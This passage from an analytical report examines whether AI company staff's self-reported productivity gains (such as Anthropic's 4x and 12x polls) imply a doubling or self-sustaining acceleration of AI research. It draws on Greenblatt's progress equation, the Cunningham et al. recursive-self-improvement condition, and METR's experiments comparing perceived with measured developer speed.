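where each term is a multiple of its normal level. With 4x labour and unchanged compute, algorithmic progress runs at 4^0.55, or about 2.14 times its normal rate.

The second step accounts for the part of AI progress that doesn't come from better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76 times the normal rate, which he gives as 1.75x.

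Under the same equation, overall progress doubles when algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That requires labour to rise by a factor of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. A true 4x gain in April 2026 would have been close to Anthropic's threshold but below it.

For October's 12x, the equation gives 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 for algorithms and about 2.9x overall, well past a doubling. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, with compute getting the remainder. At 0.3, the same 12x speeds up overall progress by only 1.7x, and at 0.7 by 4.1x. Even if every employee were right about their own work, and meant serial labour acceleration by the figure, the company might have quadrupled its pace or not even doubled it. A self-report therefore cannot settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

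This also limits how much the October answers can add to other evidence. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that interviews and surveys are "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace of capabilities progress, though "challenging to interpret". METR estimates, largely from other data, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But with a range of 1.7x to 4.1x, the surveys would have been about as consistent with a tripling. If the pace has about doubled and Greenblatt's main exponent is right, serial labour acceleration is at most about 5.3x, less than half of what staff reported.

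Converting productivity gains into overall research progress accounts for much of the gap between Amodei's estimate and his employees'. If staff in February 2026 were 2x to 2.5x as productive, as the median and mean suggest, Greenblatt's main equation implies that overall progress was 31% to 44% faster. That is still about twice Amodei's 15–20%, so staff may have overestimated their gains. But an exponent of 0.3 gives 15% to 21%, almost exactly his range, in which case the staff estimates could be accurate. These numbers alone can't show whether the employees were too optimistic or research depended more heavily on computing power than Greenblatt thinks.

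### How large a gain would double the pace

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic observed a staff productivity uplift of about 4x and estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe," or about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate. In his equation, 40x labour gives more than 5x overall progress. He suspected that Anthropic was relying on an unpublished model that gave less cause for concern than the public ones, and asked the company to publish it or let outsiders review it.

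As Greenblatt understands it, the public model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would require about 8x. His own equation is a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants, so in both, bottlenecks mean that extra labour always helps but each further increase helps less.

This table compares the estimates by the labour exponent each would need in Greenblatt's equation if algorithms still account for two-thirds of progress. The exponents for the AI Futures Project and Anthropic are calculated backwards from their totals, and these organisations may not use this equation themselves.

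| Labour exponent | Labour gain needed for 2x overall | Overall pace at 4x labour | Overall pace at 12x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, Greenblatt's high alternative | 3.7x | 2.1x | 4.1x |
| 0.55, Greenblatt's main estimate | 5.3x | 1.75x | 2.9x |
| 0.44, equivalent to the AI Futures Project's 8x | 8x | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| 0.3, Greenblatt's low alternative | 21x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 0.25, equivalent to Anthropic's 40x | 40x | 1.3x | 1.6x |

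Anthropic's figure is less outlandish than it first appears, since it requires an exponent only slightly below the lowest one Greenblatt finds plausible. A company that believed experiments on scarce chips were the main constraint could reasonably arrive at that figure. The required labour gain also depends on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. In Anthropic's worked example that share is one half, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast. This raises the required labour gain from 5.3x to 7.4x with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. Cotra's simple model gives a similar range of 4x to 9x.

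Anthropic may instead have meant that the gain reported in its poll would have to reach 40x, on the assumption that people who report 4x have a true gain much lower than that. Greenblatt considered this fair enough, but wanted Anthropic to make it clear. If this is what Anthropic meant, it didn't take the 4x literally either.

Later events count against both readings. By October, the self-reported figure had tripled from 4x to 12x, far short of a tenfold increase. Yet METR estimated that progress was already about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, and in November Anthropic declared its threshold met based on what it expected from future models. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and some of the acceleration had other causes. The October polls may also have asked something different from the April one. Even so, the system card's estimate, which was part of Anthropic's argument that it was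 far from a doubling, now looks too reassuring.

All of these conversions could be wrong in a more basic way, because they use an equation with fixed exponents, which lets the pace rise without limit as labour increases. Economists also use functions in which one scarce input can limit output, however much the other inputs grow. Suppose that 45% of the time needed to improve an algorithm goes to waiting for experiments, and that researchers can't shorten the wait. Even infinitely fast researchers would then improve algorithms only 1 / 0.45 = 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress would reach at most about 1.8x, so no labour gain could reach the threshold. Greenblatt thinks the fixed exponents are closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments or think harder about which ones to run, so assuming a completely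 fixed wait is probably too pessimistic.

### Whether the gains are large enough to sustain themselves

A company could double its pace by adopting AI and then stay at that speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when the pace would keep rising. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to make AI capabilities improve ever faster, without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

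A better AI model can make research more effective, which leads to more efficient algorithms and then to a better successor. If a one-point gain in capability leads to a further gain of more than one point, progress accelerates on its own. If the further gain is less than one point, the effect fades unless developers keep adding people or computing power.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

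- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so this is 1.
- **The research effort gained from each extra ECI point.** They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The ECI points gained from more efficient algorithms.** They estimate about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, based on how scores have risen with training compute.

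The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The authors then use Anthropic's 4x as a rough check. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. Even the 4x figure, which the authors think is very likely an overestimate, therefore gives less than 15% per point. They tentatively conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback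 is getting stronger.

They deal with bottlenecks differently from Greenblatt. They treat researchers, AI and experimental compute as a single quantity, research effort, and ask only how much it responds to better models, because they don't think anyone knows the equation for how these inputs combine. If people or chips become a bottleneck, research effort responds less and the loop may stop being self-sustaining, so passing 15% once wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration.

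The rough check overstates AI's effect in one respect, because it treats a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. The authors point out that labour is only part of research. They argue that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much research responds to that input. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share as the labour exponent, a fourfold productivity gain multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, and each ECI point is worth about 3%. With the same exponent in Greenblatt's equation, doubling overall progress would take a labour gain of nearly 16x. But the estimate dates from 2024 and is only a rough guide to the current mix of people and chips in frontier research.

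The conclusion is also sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a more recent estimate of tenfold for all stages of training. If research effort still triples, tenfold progress more than doubles the return to research, and the required gain per ECI point falls from 15% to about 7%. Anthropic's 4x, taken at face value, would then be enough. The requirement would rise again if research effort were growing faster, and there are signs that it is. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

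Better data on how labour and compute combine would narrow these ranges more than another productivity poll. Cunningham and colleagues say that a 2025 attempt to estimate from past prices how easily one can replace the other was inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Labs could more cheaply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would still be a survey of staff, but managers have to weigh researchers against compute whenever they set a budget.

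The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to be rising. For example, the self-reported gain rose from about 6x with Mythos 5 to about 12x with the newer internal model. That increase would meet the 15% condition only if it reflected a true doubling of research effort, rather than staff being more impressed by the newer model, and if the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead.

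## Experiments that compare perceived with measured speed

Testing whether people who feel faster with AI really are faster requires timing comparable work done with and without it. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025, with experienced programmers outside the AI companies. The programmers believed that AI had cut their task times by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%.

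The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The mistake participants made about their own speed still matters, because Anthropic's 4x and 12x figures are based on the same kind of judgement.

### How the 2025 trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects averaging over a million lines of code. The developers had typically worked on their projects for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

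Becker and colleagues randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, because developers left to choose would use AI where they expect it to help, which would bias the comparison. Each developer first listed real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The two groups of tasks should therefore be about equally hard. Every developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out.

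The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The first group happened to be slightly harder: the developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for these tasks, against 106 for the others. The researchers corrected for this by fitting the equation

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The change in time due to AI, for tasks of the same forecast difficulty, is then e^β − 1. Comparing the raw averages gives 34% more time with AI, while the equation gives 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

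Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts expected cuts of 39% and 38%. After using the tools, the developers still estimated a 20% cut, which was 39 percentage points too optimistic. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, at the favourable end of the interval, they were off by 22 points.

The developers kept time fairly well but misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. The 19% slowdown comes from the hours they logged themselves, which the researchers checked against screen recordings. On the recorded tasks, the logged hours gave a slowdown of 24% and the length of the recordings gave 25%.

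They were also fairly good at judging where AI would help most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to save, the more time they lost. A developer can therefore rank tasks correctly by how much AI helps and still be wrong about whether it helps on average. If this is also true of AI company staff, their answers about which work Claude speeds up most are more reliable than the multipliers they report.

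### Why they were slower and didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence was unclear for the other ten. The six they found evidence against include outdated models, an unfamiliar code editor and cheating (developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed). They call this analysis speculative because 16 developers are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

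Four of the five likely causes concern the projects and the tools. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.

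The fifth is over-optimism. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing her down could have stopped. If she kept using it because she wrongly thought it was helping, her misperception contributed to the slowdown.

The trial provides less evidence about why the developers misjudged their speed. They may have mistaken ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may also have done more within each task, in which case they were right to feel productive. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Becker and colleagues left both possibilities open.

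A later experiment offers some support for the first explanation. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 836 American adults do simple tasks, such as finding spelling errors, either alone or with GPT-4o. Another 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Their predictions for working alone were accurate, but the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than they had predicted. AI saved no time overall, but it made the work feel 0.61 points easier on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people overestimate the time AI saves because it saves them effort. This is plausible, but the people making the predictions hadn't just done the tasks, so the experiment didn't test it directly.

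*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports a placebo experiment with pointing tasks in which people expected to perform better when they believed an AI was assisting them. Their ratings after the task, however, were no higher than without the supposed AI. METR's developers, by contrast, kept most of their optimism after many hours of real use, so the word "AI" alone probably doesn't explain their mistake.

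### The follow-up and the work missing from it

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) used the same design with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out many steps on their own. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

AI cut the time the returning developers took by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. An outside reanalysis of METR's published data pooled both groups and estimated a cut of about 6%.

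METR calls these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. By late 2025, many developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to agree. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

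METR expects the refusals and withheld tasks to make the estimated speedup too low and thinks the pay cut probably made both worse. The other directions of bias in this table follow from how the trial calculates time saved.

| Problem | Effect on the estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Developers who rely on AI most refuse to take part | Too low, if AI helps them more than it helps others |
| Participants withhold tasks that AI would speed up most | Too low |
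| Lower pay discourages people from working without AI | Probably too low, because more people refuse or withhold tasks |
| Participants leave tasks unfinished when they can't use AI | Too low, if the unfinished tasks are the slow ones |
| Participants do other work while their agents run | Too low if they log the whole wait, too high if they leave out time spent supervising |
| AI changes the quality of the finished work | Too low if AI leads to better tests and documentation, too high if it leads to worse code |
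| AI changes which tasks people take on | Unclear, because the time saved may no longer match the value gained |

Withholding tasks can greatly lower the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks and withholds four of them. AI would halve the time those four take, but it saves only 4% on the six she submits. The trial measures a 4% saving, while the saving across all ten tasks is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 22%. If AI saved 90% on the four, as it does on the task that takes two hours instead of 20, the overall saving would be 38%. METR thinks that selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the developers who refuse to take part are likely to include the heaviest users of AI, and they resemble AI company staff more closely than the ones who stay.

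The follow-up probably understates the speedup, but nobody can calculate by how much without data on the missing tasks. METR's reasoning assumes that AI would have been especially helpful on the withheld tasks, and the only evidence for this is that developers expected it to be. Developers in the first trial expected too much from AI, but they ranked their tasks correctly, which is all that METR's argument requires. The outside reanalysis also supports the argument. It finds a 12% cut in time on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others, though it doesn't give margins of error.

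The refusals are weak evidence that AI speeds developers up, since most of those in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. People may just find the work more pleasant with AI.

The follow-up also doesn't show whether the gap between perceived and measured speed has changed. METR reports that some developers claimed very high speedups, but gives no average to compare with the 18% and 4%. Even with an average, the comparison would be unfair, because a developer who says AI makes her three times as fast is presumably thinking of all her work, including the tasks she kept out of the trial.

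METR has considered several ways to fix the design, most of which have drawbacks. Researchers could set the tasks themselves so that developers cannot withhold any, but the trial would be less realistic because developers would not be doing their own work. Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would reduce the withholding of tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part and the results would be less precise. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

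Another option is to give the comparison group a weaker AI tool. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) did this because people told to avoid AI often use it anyway. Half the participants had a coding agent, and the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code. People are more likely to accept this than a complete ban, but such an experiment can only show how much better an agent is than a limited chatbot, whereas Anthropic's October poll asked staff to compare themselves with how they would do without any AI.

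### What other experiments found

The largest of the 2026 experiments on perceived speed also found that people expect AI to save far more time than it does. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of simple tasks with 2,691 participants. People predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, too little to distinguish from zero. On easier versions of the tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, because writing a prompt could take longer than doing the task.

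Experience with AI made the error worse. In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI then overestimated its speed more and chose it more often for the next tasks. This is worrying for staff surveys, but the tasks were as small as adding 27 and 56, and the time it takes to write a prompt hardly matters when an agent then does a day's programming.

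Developers in an earlier trial seem to have underestimated how much AI sped them up. Freelancers with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, completed a standard programming task 56% faster than those without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they estimated their own productivity gain at only about 35%. The task was to build a simple web server, and GitHub's own researchers measured the result, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The underestimate could be chance, because the confidence interval for the measured gain runs from 21% to 89%, which includes 35%. The trial is still a reason not to assume that people always overestimate the gain.

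In a trial of AI tools for product design, participants saved 20% of their time and rated the work 16% easier, according to *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026). The two figures are similar, but rating a task as easier isn't the same as estimating how long it took, so the trial is weak evidence of how accurately designers would have judged their speed.

An accurate measurement of speed can overstate how much AI helps in the long run. The 54 students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues had to build a small web game and later add features to it. Those with an agent built the game faster and more accurately than those with a chatbot, but understood their code much less. When they had to extend it without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group. They still preferred the agent, although they knew they understood less. If the experiment had stopped after the first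 task, it would have shown a clear gain but not how little of that gain remained in the second task.

*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of the task, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. At an AI company, poor understanding of the code could slow later research, and timing the work or surveying developers about their productivity might not detect this.

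### What the gap implies for AI company staff

None of these experiments measured AI company staff using the latest models. Those staff differ from METR's original participants in most of the ways that seemed to cause the slowdown. Their models are far more reliable, they have much more practice, and some of their code is new and written for a single experiment. The 19% slowdown is therefore almost no evidence of how much AI affects their speed, but they could still misjudge it.

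People who report large speedups might make smaller errors, because a large effect is harder to miss. On a task that would take an hour without AI, developers in the first trial would take about 71 minutes with it but believe they had taken about 48. People are unlikely to believe that a task took a tenth of the usual time when it actually took longer. But staff who report being 12x as productive might really be only 5x as productive. That difference matters for judging whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, and no experiment has tested how well people can detect it.

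The errors could also be larger now than in 2025. METR's developers switched between working with and without AI, so they had recent experience of both and still got the comparison wrong. A researcher who has used AI for everything for a year has to remember or imagine how long her work would take without it. If she runs several agents at once, she may not know how long each task takes with AI either.

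The same 2025 result supports very different fixed corrections to self-reports, depending on whether the error is measured as a difference in time saved or as a ratio of speeds. The developers overestimated the cut in time by 39 percentage points. In terms of speed, they thought they were working 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were actually working 1 / 1.19 = 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

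Dividing Anthropic's 12x by 1.5 leaves 8x. A 12x speedup is also a 92% cut in time, and subtracting 39 percentage points from that leaves a 53% cut, or about 2.1x. Under Greenblatt's main equation, a true labour gain of 8x would more than double the pace of AI progress, while 2.1x would fall well short of doubling it. For the earlier 4x, the two corrections give 2.7x and 1.6x. The trial doesn't show which correction is right, or whether either applies to gains this large.

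A company that wants to rule out a dangerous acceleration has an incentive to choose the larger correction, or to cite the small speedups in METR's follow-up. Either could make it underestimate the acceleration. Its staff may exaggerate less than METR's developers did, or even underestimate their gains, as the Copilot users seem to have done, and the follow-up probably missed much of the work that AI speeds up most. Before a company discounts its staff's estimates, it should measure how wrong those estimates are for the staff's own work with the models they currently use.

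## How familiarity with a model affects judgements about it

A company that surveys its staff about a model has to decide whom to ask. People who use AI all day know the most about what it can do, but they may also be its most enthusiastic supporters. Familiarity with AI can mean at least four things, and each can raise or lower estimates of the model's usefulness or ability.

| What the person has | How it may raise the estimate | How it may lower the estimate |
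|---|---|---|
| Time with the particular model | She finds better prompts and harder tasks it can do | She runs into its rarer failures |
| Heavy use of AI tools in general | She likes them, picks tasks that suit them and loses practice at working without them | She gives a new model only the tasks its predecessor could handle |
| Mastery of her own work and code | She gives better instructions and can hand over more | AI has less to add, and she notices its mistakes |
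| Knowledge of research on misperception | Unlikely to raise it | She discounts her own impression, perhaps too much |

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Much of the evidence comes from the survey METR ran between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each. On average, respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months, but coding agents for only seven.

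About 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, a far lower rate than among its own staff and their contacts. METR warns that this could have biased the results considerably, because people who finish such a survey may have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views on it.

METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever the respondent, her team or her managers would find valuable. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reproduces the value questions. One is how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, her team would need to replace her. Another is how many months she would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The third is what fraction of her current value she could still produce if she lost her AI tools. The question about copies is close to Greenblatt's parallel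 labour acceleration, and the one about months to his serial version.

The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for the question about speed, and the question about fractions produced the lowest answers. The discrepancy surprised METR. Somebody who would have needed twice as long without AI should also say that she would have produced half the value in the same time. In Greenblatt's main equation, a labour gain of 1.4x makes AI progress 14% faster and a gain of 2x makes it 31% faster, so rewording a question about the same quantity can more than double the estimated speed-up.

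METR also asked respondents to recall their value gain in March 2025 and forecast it for March 2027. The medians were 1.3x for 2025, 2x for 2026 and 2.5x for 2027. METR notes that 1.3x roughly matches what developers in its 2025 trial believed at the time. But those developers were slower with AI, so respondents who remember a gain of 1.3x may be repeating the same mistake.

### Why speed gains exceed value gains

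People with access to AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that hardly matters to a researcher's project. A few hours of such work can account for most of the reported gain. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If she works 40 hours and AI doesn't speed up the other 36, the same work would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours without it. She can truthfully report a 3.9x speedup, even though the gain comes from a website she would otherwise not have built.

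In a separate note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) explains that the gain in value should lie between the speedup on the tasks people did before AI and the speedup on the tasks they do now. Suppose an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. If AI cuts a code change to one hour, she goes from finishing 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day to finishing 4 of each.

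- **Old tasks:** her previous day's work now takes 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 1.67x.
- **New tasks:** her current day's work would have taken 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 hours instead of 8, a gain of 3x.
- **Value:** if value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from √3.2 to √16, a gain of 2.24x.

METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been estimating the gain on new tasks, the largest of the three.

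The gap widens as AI gets faster at some tasks but not others. If both tasks took an hour before and AI only halves the time for a code change, the gain is 1.33x on the old tasks, 1.5x on the new tasks and 1.41x in value. AI would have to make code changes 23 times as fast for the gain on new tasks to reach the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October, and value would then rise only √23 = 4.8 times. This is slightly less than the 5.3x that would double the pace of AI progress under Greenblatt's main equation. The result depends on METR's simple formula for value, but it gives a reason not to assume that 12x in speed corresponds to 8x in value just because METR's respondents reported 3x in speed and 2x in value.

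METR's ordering also assumes that people know where AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly. A researcher who overestimates how much AI helps with some kind of work may do too much of it and produce less value than she could. People who have reorganised their whole week around AI may therefore have gained a lot, or may only have expected to gain a lot.

### Do heavy users gain more, or only report more?

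In METR's survey, people reported larger value gains if they used AI more, had more experience with it, or used Claude Code or Codex. People who spent less of their time coding reported smaller gains. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026), another survey of developers, also finds that heavier users perceive themselves as more productive, but notes that this isn't evidence of an objective improvement.

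Heavy users may really benefit more from AI, because they have learned to use it well or because their work suits it. They may also use it a lot because they overrate it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

The 2025 trial offers only weak evidence that practice helps. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer who had reported more experience than that seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

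Using a tool can make people think more highly of it without any visible change in their work. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) studied engineers at a large software company. Before the trial, 86% of regular users of GitHub Copilot considered AI coding tools useful, compared with 44% of the others. The researchers then gave a random group of newcomers to Copilot access for three weeks. The group's average agreement that such tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, but the company's records showed no significant effect on their code changes, pull requests or time spent coding.

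This experiment is probably the closest to a test of familiarity among professionals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Butler and colleagues compared the newcomers' beliefs with their own earlier answers, not with the change in the control group. Only 106 of 228 participants completed the study and followed its rules, so it could easily have missed a real productivity gain, and the newcomers may have been right that Copilot was useful.

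Yu and colleagues randomised people's exposure to AI, and using it for just two small tasks made them overestimate its speed more. Nobody appears to have randomly varied how long professionals use a frontier model before they judge it. Heavy users are also the hardest to test, since many refuse to work without AI even for pay.

Heavy use can also raise a reported gain by making people worse at working without AI. Suppose an engineer completes three projects a month with AI and could complete two without it, a gain of 1.5x. If she gets out of practice and could now complete only 1.5 without AI, her gain rises to 2x, although she still completes three with it. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility for experienced Cursor users. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and those whose main concern was dependency on the tools reported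 the highest productivity gains in the second round, though not in the first. They may have depended on AI because it helped them so much, but some may have lost the ability to work without it. A company whose staff lost practice could report a rising gain from AI while its research moved no faster.

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't seem to protect people from overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points on average, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. However, the study measured how well people judged their own answers, and someone who is bad at that could still be good at judging how much time AI saves.

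### Mastery of one's own work

AI helps people less with work they already know well. In the 2025 trial, it slowed developers down more on tasks they considered themselves experienced in and on tasks they could do without looking things up. One developer who was new to a tool called Git hooks thought his task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of the code, thought an agent could not do better than he could. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern moderate.

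Survey respondents are least accurate at estimating how long work would have taken without AI when the work is unfamiliar to them. Someone writing her first web interface can't compare the model's work with many similar tasks of her own, as an expert could, and she may also report her largest gain there. This could matter at Anthropic, where staff use Claude to work outside their specialities. Anthropic reported in a 2025 study of its staff that security staff use Claude to analyse unfamiliar code and safety researchers use it to build visualisations of their data.

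Expertise can also help people get more out of a model. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often and got Claude to do more work per instruction, though experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. This doesn't contradict the 2025 trial. An expert may succeed more often with AI than a novice and still gain less from it, because she would also have done well without it.

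### Very large claims and METR's cautious staff

METR checked the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain, or at least that any enormously more valuable work wasn't publicly visible. Two others made claims about AI agents that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

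METR admits that this check was informal and left a lot of room for the reviewers' biases. The most extreme answers in any survey are also the most likely to be exaggerated, so the check is weak evidence on whether the median of 1.4x to 2x is too high. It is a reason for caution about Anthropic's October polls, in which the *average* answer was about 12x. Anthropic's staff had a much newer model and were probably thinking of speed, so they could be right, but confirming that would require looking at their output.

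METR offers four explanations for why its own employees reported the smallest value gains from AI of any group. Its staff may know that people overestimate AI's help and correct for it, making their estimates more accurate, or they may overcorrect. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less free to switch to work where AI adds a lot of value. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

That explanation is plausible but flattering to METR. Nobody measured the respondents' true gains, so the survey can't distinguish it from overcorrection. METR could use data it already has to test the two explanations about work, by comparing its staff with other respondents who divide their time similarly and use AI as much.

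The difference in response rates could explain some of the gap too. If METR's staff answered because their employer was running the survey, the staff who responded would include people with no strong views on AI. The few strangers who answered an email may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. METR's staff could then report smaller gains than other respondents without being any better at judging those gains.

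### Whom a company should ask

A survey of heavy users can overstate a company's average gain even if every answer is correct. If a tenth of the staff are heavy users with a true gain of 5x and the rest have a gain of 1.5x, the company average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85x. A survey of 15 heavy users and three others would give an average of 4.4x. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.5 relied mostly on heavy users, and the one on Opus 4.6 included a wider group. The median gain was 2x in both surveys, but the model had also changed, so the matching medians don't show that the choice of people made no difference.

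Heavy users are the right people to ask about what a model can do at its best. They are more likely to find a prompt or tool that gets the model to do a whole job, and one such case is enough to cast doubt on a rule-out claim. Their enthusiasm is also less of a problem here, because overrating the model would make the company more cautious. Someone still has to check whether the model did the job.

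People who have had a model for only a few days may miss much of what it can do. Some engineers in the three-week trial by Butler and colleagues complained that Copilot couldn't help with a certain kind of work, then learned how to use it for that work before the trial ended. The researchers also cite a finding that people needed about 11 weeks with a Microsoft office assistant before they reported being more productive. Coding agents may be quicker to learn, but a company often wants its staff's verdict before a release, when few of them can have used the model for 11 weeks.

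Someone who has used a model only briefly may not have seen some of its failures or abilities. If a model does something on one in 20 attempts, a person who gives it ten tasks has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of never seeing it. They may overestimate the model if they miss a failure, or underestimate it if they miss a success. Underestimating it is the more dangerous error when a company wants to rule out a capability, and METR worried that the less experienced respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey might have done so.

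METR advises companies to ask carefully about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff. A company could also publish how many hours each respondent had used the model, which it should be able to get from its usage logs. If respondents who had used the model more consistently thought it more capable, the others may not have had enough time to discover what it can do.

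## Records of work: code, transcripts and ratings of automation

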